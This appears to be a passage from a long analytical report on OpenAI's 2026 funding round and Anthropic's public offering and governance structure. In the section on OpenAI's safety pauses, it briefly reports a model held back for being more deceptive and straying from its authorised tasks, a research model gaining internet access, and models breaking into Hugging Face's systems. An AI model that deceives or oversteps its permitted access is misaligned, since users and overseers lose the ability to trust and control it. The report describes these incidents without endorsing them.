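| September | OpenAI seeks $30 billion | At least $1.4 trillion | Financial Times, six unnamed people |
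| End of October | OpenAI cuts the target to about $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Financial Times |
| 6 November | Investors have paid $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | Bloomberg and Reuters, unnamed sources |
| 12 November | OpenAI has raised $15 billion | $1.25 trillion | Social media post crediting CNBC |
| 1 December | About $11 billion secured, deadline extended | $1.25 trillion | Financial Times |

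Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that some investors reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares. Deutscher reported that OpenAI received the first $11 billion a week later and that up to $9 billion more might follow. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) also gave the $11 billion figure.

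The higher figure of $15 billion, which 24/7 Wall St. took from the social media post, may have included non-binding promises from investors. The Financial Times report of 1 December is later and more detailed. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of that report in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, OpenAI had secured about $11 billion and was giving investors more time to supply the rest. The best current estimate is therefore that OpenAI has secured a little over half of its reduced target, with the round still open.

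In mid-November, Friar described the round differently, calling it unplanned and opportunistic. She said it began when investors got in touch after a well-known publication wrongly reported that OpenAI was raising money. Investors may well have called, but her account is hard to reconcile with that of six people who said OpenAI had set out to raise $30 billion, or with a financial adviser who told the Financial Times that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. The adviser also said that no wealthy clients had shown interest.

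The investors reportedly complained mostly about money. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, including the cost of paying staff in shares, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that investors also found its accounts opaque. Part of the problem was *annualised revenue*, which is sales over a short period projected over a year, so that about $4.2 billion in one month becomes $50 billion a year. In September, OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them the month before.

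Investors did not name Altman in any of these complaints, and AI shares were falling generally. But investors who cannot rely on a company's figures have a complaint against the people who supply those figures, and Altman is in charge of fundraising.

In reply, OpenAI told the Financial Times that its annualised revenue had risen by more than 70 per cent in the third quarter, that its business revenue had doubled, and that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. It expects revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. Brockman acknowledged in early November that growth had slowed in the first half of the year, but said it had recovered after the release of a new model in June.

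Anthropic's listing gave investors something to compare OpenAI with. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the listing's "biggest loser". Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that OpenAI is in a "down-round trap", where a *down round* is a sale of shares at a lower price than earlier investors paid. Pejic expects any listing to value OpenAI far below $1.25 trillion, which would raise less cash and damage confidence in the company.

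Valuing OpenAI by comparison with Anthropic gives very different results depending on the day's Anthropic share price. Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, which was about $17 billion for the quarter. OpenAI's revenue for the quarter was about $10 billion, so the same multiple would value it at roughly $880 billion. By 1 December Anthropic's shares had risen from the offering price of $83 to more than $110, a multiple of about 29. That would value OpenAI at about $1.17 trillion, close to what it is asking. Both estimates favour OpenAI because they leave out its much larger losses.

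The round also raised the valuation OpenAI must reach at listing to spare its investors a loss. In June Altman was holding out for $1 trillion, which would have given everyone who had invested by then a gain. Investors who buy at $1.25 trillion would lose a fifth of their money at that valuation. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI may have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improves. OpenAI accepted this risk for a fairly small sum. The Information reported in early December that the company was on track to spend $45 billion more cash in 2026 than it took in. At that rate $11 billion lasts about three months, and the full $20 billion a little over five. If the investors who committed $122 billion in March pay in full, OpenAI also has what remains of that money and is not close to running out.

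### Safety decisions that cost time

OpenAI paused some of its work twice during these months and held back a finished model. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding good results, Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the second pause and the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also reviews each model before its own staff may use it and again before release. It says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

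The held-back model was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

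The timing made these decisions more damaging, because OpenAI was trying to raise $30 billion in September and a new model in October would have given investors something to be excited about. OpenAI had to cut its target within about a month of shelving the model, although the reported complaints were about price, cash and accounts, not the missing release. Nobody has published an estimate of the lost revenue. The pauses affected training and testing, so OpenAI could keep selling its existing models.

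These choices show that the company was willing to accept short delays while it needed money. They are weaker evidence that it would resist its investors. Weiss describes an investor who threatens to withhold money unless a company releases a product early, and no report suggests anyone made such a threat over GPT-6.1 Astra. Investors may even have welcomed the delay. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and on 10 September the company launched a version of ChatGPT for banks and other financial firms. A model that deceives its users or ignores limits on its authority would be hard to sell to these customers, and a scandal shortly before a listing could cost far more than a month's delay.

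The pauses support part of Altman's case for staying private. OpenAI could stop training for eleven days without watching its share price or preparing for shareholder lawsuits. But staying private also meant that outsiders learned only what the company and the press chose to tell them, and most of the detail came from OpenAI itself in November.

### Restraint without control

Investors limited how much money OpenAI could raise in 2026 and at what price, but they left Altman to decide how to respond. They would not supply $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and the fall in SpaceX's shares persuaded the company to delay its share sale. When Altman's advisers told him in June that he could have either an early listing or a valuation of $1 trillion, he chose to wait. No major investor has publicly asked for him to be replaced as chief executive.

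Investors who already own a large stake in OpenAI have good reason to keep their doubts private. Suppose an investor owns 2 per cent of the company, worth $25 billion at the current valuation of $1.25 trillion. If the valuation fell to $1 trillion, the stake would lose $5 billion. The investor might think $1 trillion is the right price and still put in another $1 billion at the current valuation. The new shares would be overpriced by about $200 million, a small cost compared with the paper loss that a failed round might cause. Publicly criticising Altman would endanger the same $5 billion. This may help explain how OpenAI could raise $11 billion from its backers while the adviser's wealthy clients, who had no stake to protect, stayed away.

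The Helion talks suggest a more personal kind of dependence. Altman asked SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was completing a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal himself, which surprised some of his staff. The Journal's account does not establish whether Son simply liked the technology or found it awkward to refuse Altman a favour because he wanted a good relationship with OpenAI.

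Altman has less protection than Musk or Zuckerberg because he has no votes of his own. His position depends on the Foundation's directors and their expectation that investors and staff would punish them for removing him. The shareholders who suggested Taylor were challenging that expectation, but they had little leverage because owners of private shares cannot easily sell when they lose confidence in a leader. After a listing, they could sell easily, and the directors would see within hours of any announcement how much of OpenAI's share price investors attributed to Altman.

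## Founders, trustees and shareholders in Anthropic's public offering, 2021 to 2026

Anthropic went public in the same year that OpenAI postponed its own listing. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at an offering price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The buyers got almost no say in running the company, because seven founders control most of the shareholder votes and a trust whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors.

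### The founding and the trust

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in January 2021. The company is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic said the legal freedom this form gives directors was not enough, so it also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in 2023.

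The trust's designers included a Yale law professor, John Morley, and two partners at Anthropic's law firm, David Berger and Amy Simmerman. Their *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a group of experts in AI and ethics who would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of Anthropic's board. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, had controlled its business from the start.

The trust was slow to use its full power. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated summary of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, gives November 2024 as the final date for phasing in the trust's rights. But the trust's appointees did not hold a majority, with four of the seven board seats, until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, became a director. They lost that majority in May, when Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned, and the trustees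 had not replaced him by early October, according to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

That left six directors. The trust had chosen Narasimhan, Chris Liddell and Reed Hastings, the Netflix founder whose hold over his shareholders Hamdani and Kastiel studied. Shareholders had chosen the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, an investor. Under the rules before the offering, the chief executive could break a tie. The prospectus gives the trust a majority of the board's authorised seats, so the trust can still lose its majority of sitting directors by leaving a seat empty.

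### Who the trustees are and what they can do

The trust has five seats, and four people held them when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, identified them as follows:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
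- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security and joined in October

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust agreement may contain further rules about who can serve, but Anthropic had not published it by early October. Turnover has been high. Zachary Robinson, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, left the trust around the time Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined. Anthropic published a farewell in which Robinson praised its leaders' commitment to safety. By October Cuéllar was no longer a trustee either.

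None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety. Two early trustees with that background have left, and one of them, Paul Christiano, joined the board of OpenAI's Foundation in September 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". People who have led independent institutions may be good at resisting pressure, but these trustees will need others to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

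The trustees' main power is to elect and remove their directors. The prospectus explicitly denies them authority over strategy and daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Before the offering, Anthropic also had to notify them in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. They could then ask their directors to intervene, but unlike OpenAI's safety committee, they had no veto of their own.

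Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the company's board than their counterparts at OpenAI's Foundation. None of the four trustees was also a director of Anthropic, whereas nine of the Foundation's 11 directors help to run the business they supervise. But Anthropic's trustees probably know less about the business as a result, and have to rely on the company's directors for information.

### The kill switch

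To address guardians whom nobody can dismiss, Fried and Reiter propose a *kill switch*, a provision that lets a large majority of shareholders end the guardians' power. Fortune (2026) reported that they consider Anthropic a better model than OpenAI but do not think it has removed the tension between mission and profit.

Anthropic's earlier certificate allowed the trust to be changed in two ways. One required the agreement of holders of 75 per cent of the founders' voting common stock, and the other required 85 per cent of all voting power. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the second threshold was lower at first and rose after the trust's powers took full effect. Once it was 85 per cent, investors with slightly more than 15 per cent of the votes could block a change by that route.

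Anthropic amended the certificate in September 2026, and loops found nothing in the new version that would let shareholders override the trust. The trust's special share could become an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholder agreed. If a power to override the trust still existed, it had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

The offering changed who could overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees can do so together. Public shareholders cannot do so on their own under any rule that requires half of the general votes, because they hold at most 49.9 per cent. If the old 85 per cent threshold applied to the new votes, the founders would have 50.1 per cent and need another 34.9 points, or about 70 per cent of the public's votes.

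Fried and Reiter had in mind a kill switch that outside investors would use to stop guardians from destroying the company's value. Founders and staff might use it for that reason too, but they could also use it to protect a chief executive whom the trust's directors had dismissed.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's governance as novel. It divides shareholders' usual rights among five classes:

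| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust, with one share | Elects and removes a majority of the authorised directors | None |
| F | The founders' company, with one share | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
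| A | The public and the founders | One vote per share, but at most 49.9 per cent in total | Yes |

The trust, through its Class T shares, chooses most of the directors but has no general vote on other matters, such as shareholder resolutions. The founders' Class F shares allow them to win those votes and choose the remaining directors, so public shareholders cannot elect any director against the founders' wishes.

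The founders needed a special share because they owned little of the company. Each had about 240 million Class A shares. At the offering price of $83, Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation implies roughly 18 billion shares in total, so each founder owned about 1.3 per cent and all seven about 9 per cent. In August, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that the extra votes would help insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. In September, Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

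The founders keep 50.1 per cent of the vote however many shares Anthropic sells, so they win every general vote on which most of them agree. This is valuable to a company with such large computing bills, because founders normally lose some control each time they raise money. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes, which leaves the decision to public shareholders.

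The founders' company includes only Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann has also worked at Anthropic since it began, and the company called him a co-founder less than two weeks before it filed its prospectus. A footnote in the prospectus describes him as "often referred to as a co-founder" and excludes him from the group (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

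Employees receive Class E shares on top of any ordinary shares they own. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares as carrying tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Anthropic's large suppliers hold Class N shares, which exclude them from general votes, but they can still put pressure on the company through its computing contracts. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when suppliers sell them to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into its Public Benefit Fund.

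### If outside shareholders oppose a costly safety decision

If Anthropic held back a profitable model for safety reasons and its share price fell by a third, shareholders could propose a resolution or vote against directors, but the founders could defeat them. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned in the prospectus that Class A holders' votes would usually not change the result.

Shareholders could also sue the directors for failing to balance shareholders' interests against the mission. The listing lowers the minimum holding needed to sue from 2 per cent of the shares, worth $30 billion at the offering valuation, to $2 million worth, or about 24,000 shares at $83. Winning would still be hard, because Anthropic devoted about 94 pages of its prospectus to risks, by Nolan's count, and investors could not easily argue that they had not been warned.

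Selling shares would probably have more effect than suing. A low share price would make new capital more expensive and reduce the value of employees' shares. But Anthropic can wait longer than most labs for investors to change their minds. Tully's figure of $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, plus about $79 billion from the offering, comes to roughly $200 billion. Anthropic has to pay $70 billion for computing and infrastructure within twelve months. At that rate its money would last almost three years even with no revenue, though staff and other costs would shorten that period and the computing bills due later are much larger.

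The founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which reduces their personal interest in the share price. If the price fell by a third from $83, each founder's stake would lose about $6.6 billion in value, but only $1.3 billion of that would come from the part they intend to keep. They may still care about the rest, since it would fund causes they support.

Employees have made no such collective pledge. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that they could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day. Most of their holdings therefore remained exposed to a fall in the share price. A safety decision that the founders and the trust's directors both supported could survive a shareholder revolt, but would be harder to maintain if valuable staff began to leave.

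### If the trust's directors want to remove Amodei

On a full board of seven, the trust's four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei over the objections of the other three. With one of the trust's seats vacant, as in October, the same split would produce a three-three tie. The chief executive's tie-breaking vote does not apply when he has a conflict of interest, as he surely would over his own dismissal. If he had to abstain completely, the trust's directors would win three to two.

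Only the trustees can remove the directors they elected. Because the founders cannot use Class F to dismiss these directors, Amodei's job is less secure than Musk's at SpaceX or Zuckerberg's at Meta. A majority of the trustees could replace these directors for dismissing him or for refusing to do so.

Amodei's best defence would be the one Mowshowitz identified, an alliance of founders and staff against the trust. Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in November 2023, and on Mowshowitz's reading they could also help the founders defeat the trust legally. The trust's directors would therefore have to persuade the staff, before dismissing him or very soon afterwards, that they had good reasons.

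They would also need support from some of the founders. Daniela Amodei chairs the board, and the other founders include the chief science officer, the chief compute officer and the chief architect. If most of the seven opposed the dismissal, a successor might face a vote to overrule the trust and the loss of the people best able to run the company's research. If the founders were divided, Class F would follow the public's votes, and a trust with a credible successor would have a much better chance.

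### If most of the founders leave

Founder control ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. Four could therefore leave without ending it, and two of the remaining three could then decide by majority how to cast 50.1 per cent of the general votes, however few shares they owned.

If a fifth founder left and nobody restored the minimum within 90 days, the Class F share would disappear. Class A shareholders would then hold the general votes and could elect the directors that the trust does not elect. They still would not control the board, because Class T has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. The trust might then face its first serious test without its creators or a founder group that could support or overrule it.

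Dina reported that the founders may also name a confidential, ranked list of successors. Investors therefore can't know in advance who might inherit part of the controlling vote. If a successor could count towards the minimum of three, the arrangement might last much longer than the founders' careers.

A mass departure of Anthropic's founders looks unlikely for now. All seven attended the opening bell at Nasdaq, almost six years after they founded the company. By contrast, xAI had reportedly lost all 11 of its original researchers within about three years, and Thinking Machines lost half its founders within a year. But if five of Anthropic's founders left close together, the cause would probably be a crisis, and the trustees would take charge when experienced managers were hardest to find.

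### How far Anthropic depends on its founders

Anthropic justifies its seven founders' permanent voting majority by their personal qualities. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reports that Anthropic called them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in an early copy of the filing seen by Reuters. The argument is stronger if the founders are hard to replace, but that would also give investors more reason to worry about losing them.

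Mowshowitz titled his notes on the company's dependence on staff "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People", a joke about the slogan OpenAI's employees posted online when they wanted Altman back.

Nolan listed Amodei's reputation among the five most striking risks in the prospectus. This risk is separate from the possibility that he might leave, since his reputation could harm the company while he remains in charge. Amodei attracts unusual attention for a chief executive. He has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent, and his company is fighting the US government in court. Supporters may trust him because he speaks openly about such dangers, but his remarks could also worry customers or officials.

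Anthropic has little financial leverage over him. He received nearly $18 million in 2025, but his Class A shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price. He would keep most of that wealth if he resigned, and he has promised to give most of it away.

Anthropic may come to depend less on its ordinary engineers. It merges more than 80 per cent of its production code through Claude, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026). If models could also do much of the research, a threat by staff to leave would worry directors less than it did at OpenAI. But the board would then have to trust the models more, and Anthropic warned in its filing that relying on Claude could make it harder to see what is happening in its own operations.

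### Why investors accepted founder control

Investors in technology companies are used to buying shares with limited voting power. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. So did 41 per cent of all new listings that year, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades.

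Ritter found that technology companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This is only weak evidence that founder control improves a company, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra voting power. The higher returns may come from the businesses they built before listing them.

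Anthropic's investors might also accept Class F because it protects them if the trustees turn out to be the reckless guardians that Fried and Reiter fear. The founders and staff can together overrule the trustees. The founders have built a fast-growing business, and an investor who trusts their commercial judgement may prefer to rely on their votes rather than on a kill switch that requires agreement among thousands of shareholders.

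The main reason to pay less for the shares is that the founders' share of the votes will increasingly exceed their share of the company. If they keep their pledges and own no other shares, their combined holding will fall from about 9 per cent of the company to less than 2 per cent, but they will still have 50.1 per cent of the general votes. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98 per cent of their shares and still have a say. The pledges make the founders less likely to put profit before safety, but also mean they would bear little of the cost of a bad commercial decision.

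Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from some requirements for independent directors. Investors who distrust the founders cannot rely on those requirements for protection and would have to sell their shares.

The structure did not seem to deter buyers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the shares opened at $111.50, 34 per cent above the offering price, and that Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. The investment bank Needham began its coverage with a "buy" rating and a target of $150. At the start of December the price was still above $110. The strong demand shows that investors would accept the structure. They might have paid even more for shares with ordinary votes, but no such shares exist for comparison.

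### Whether the structure protects the mission

In February 2026 Anthropic's leaders refused a US government demand at considerable risk to the business, but they also withdrew a safety commitment that might have slowed the company down.

The government wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because this would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a "supply-chain risk". In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

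According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in the prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra contractual protection. Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that its leaders will accept a commercial loss for some principles. It is weaker evidence about the new share structure, because they refused months before the founders received special votes and before the trust's directors had a majority.

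The other decision concerned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. The original version "implicitly" required the company to pause training temporarily if its models outran its safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the policy, describes a critic whom employees told more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the sirens. The essay also points out that the pause followed from the policy's logic and was never an explicit promise. In February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

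Critics returned to this decision just before the listing. On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The shares rose by a third the next day, so the criticism had no obvious effect on demand.

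By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had already said in its prospectus that it was willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for its competitors. But it would adopt the other measures in *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from AI company insiders, only if the whole industry did. It also said that its business would lose to rivals if it did not achieve "closing the loop", its term for using AI to improve AI. Anthropic therefore does not deny that it is trying to build self-improving systems, but argues that stopping alone would let a competitor take the lead.

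This argument has some force because a pause by one company may do little for safety if less careful competitors continue. But every leading lab can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. Special votes protect the founders from shareholders who want faster growth, but not from the competitive pressure Anthropic describes.

Mowshowitz also suspects that the prospectus understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, because the company wanted to look normal to investors. If he is right, its leaders may act more cautiously than they told investors they would. Shareholders could do little to stop them, but the public would have no firm commitment to hold them to.

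The February reversal took place before the trust's directors gained a majority, so it does not show how they would use one. With all four seats filled, they could vote to restore the commitment to pause. But if Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, the founders and employees could then overrule the trust.
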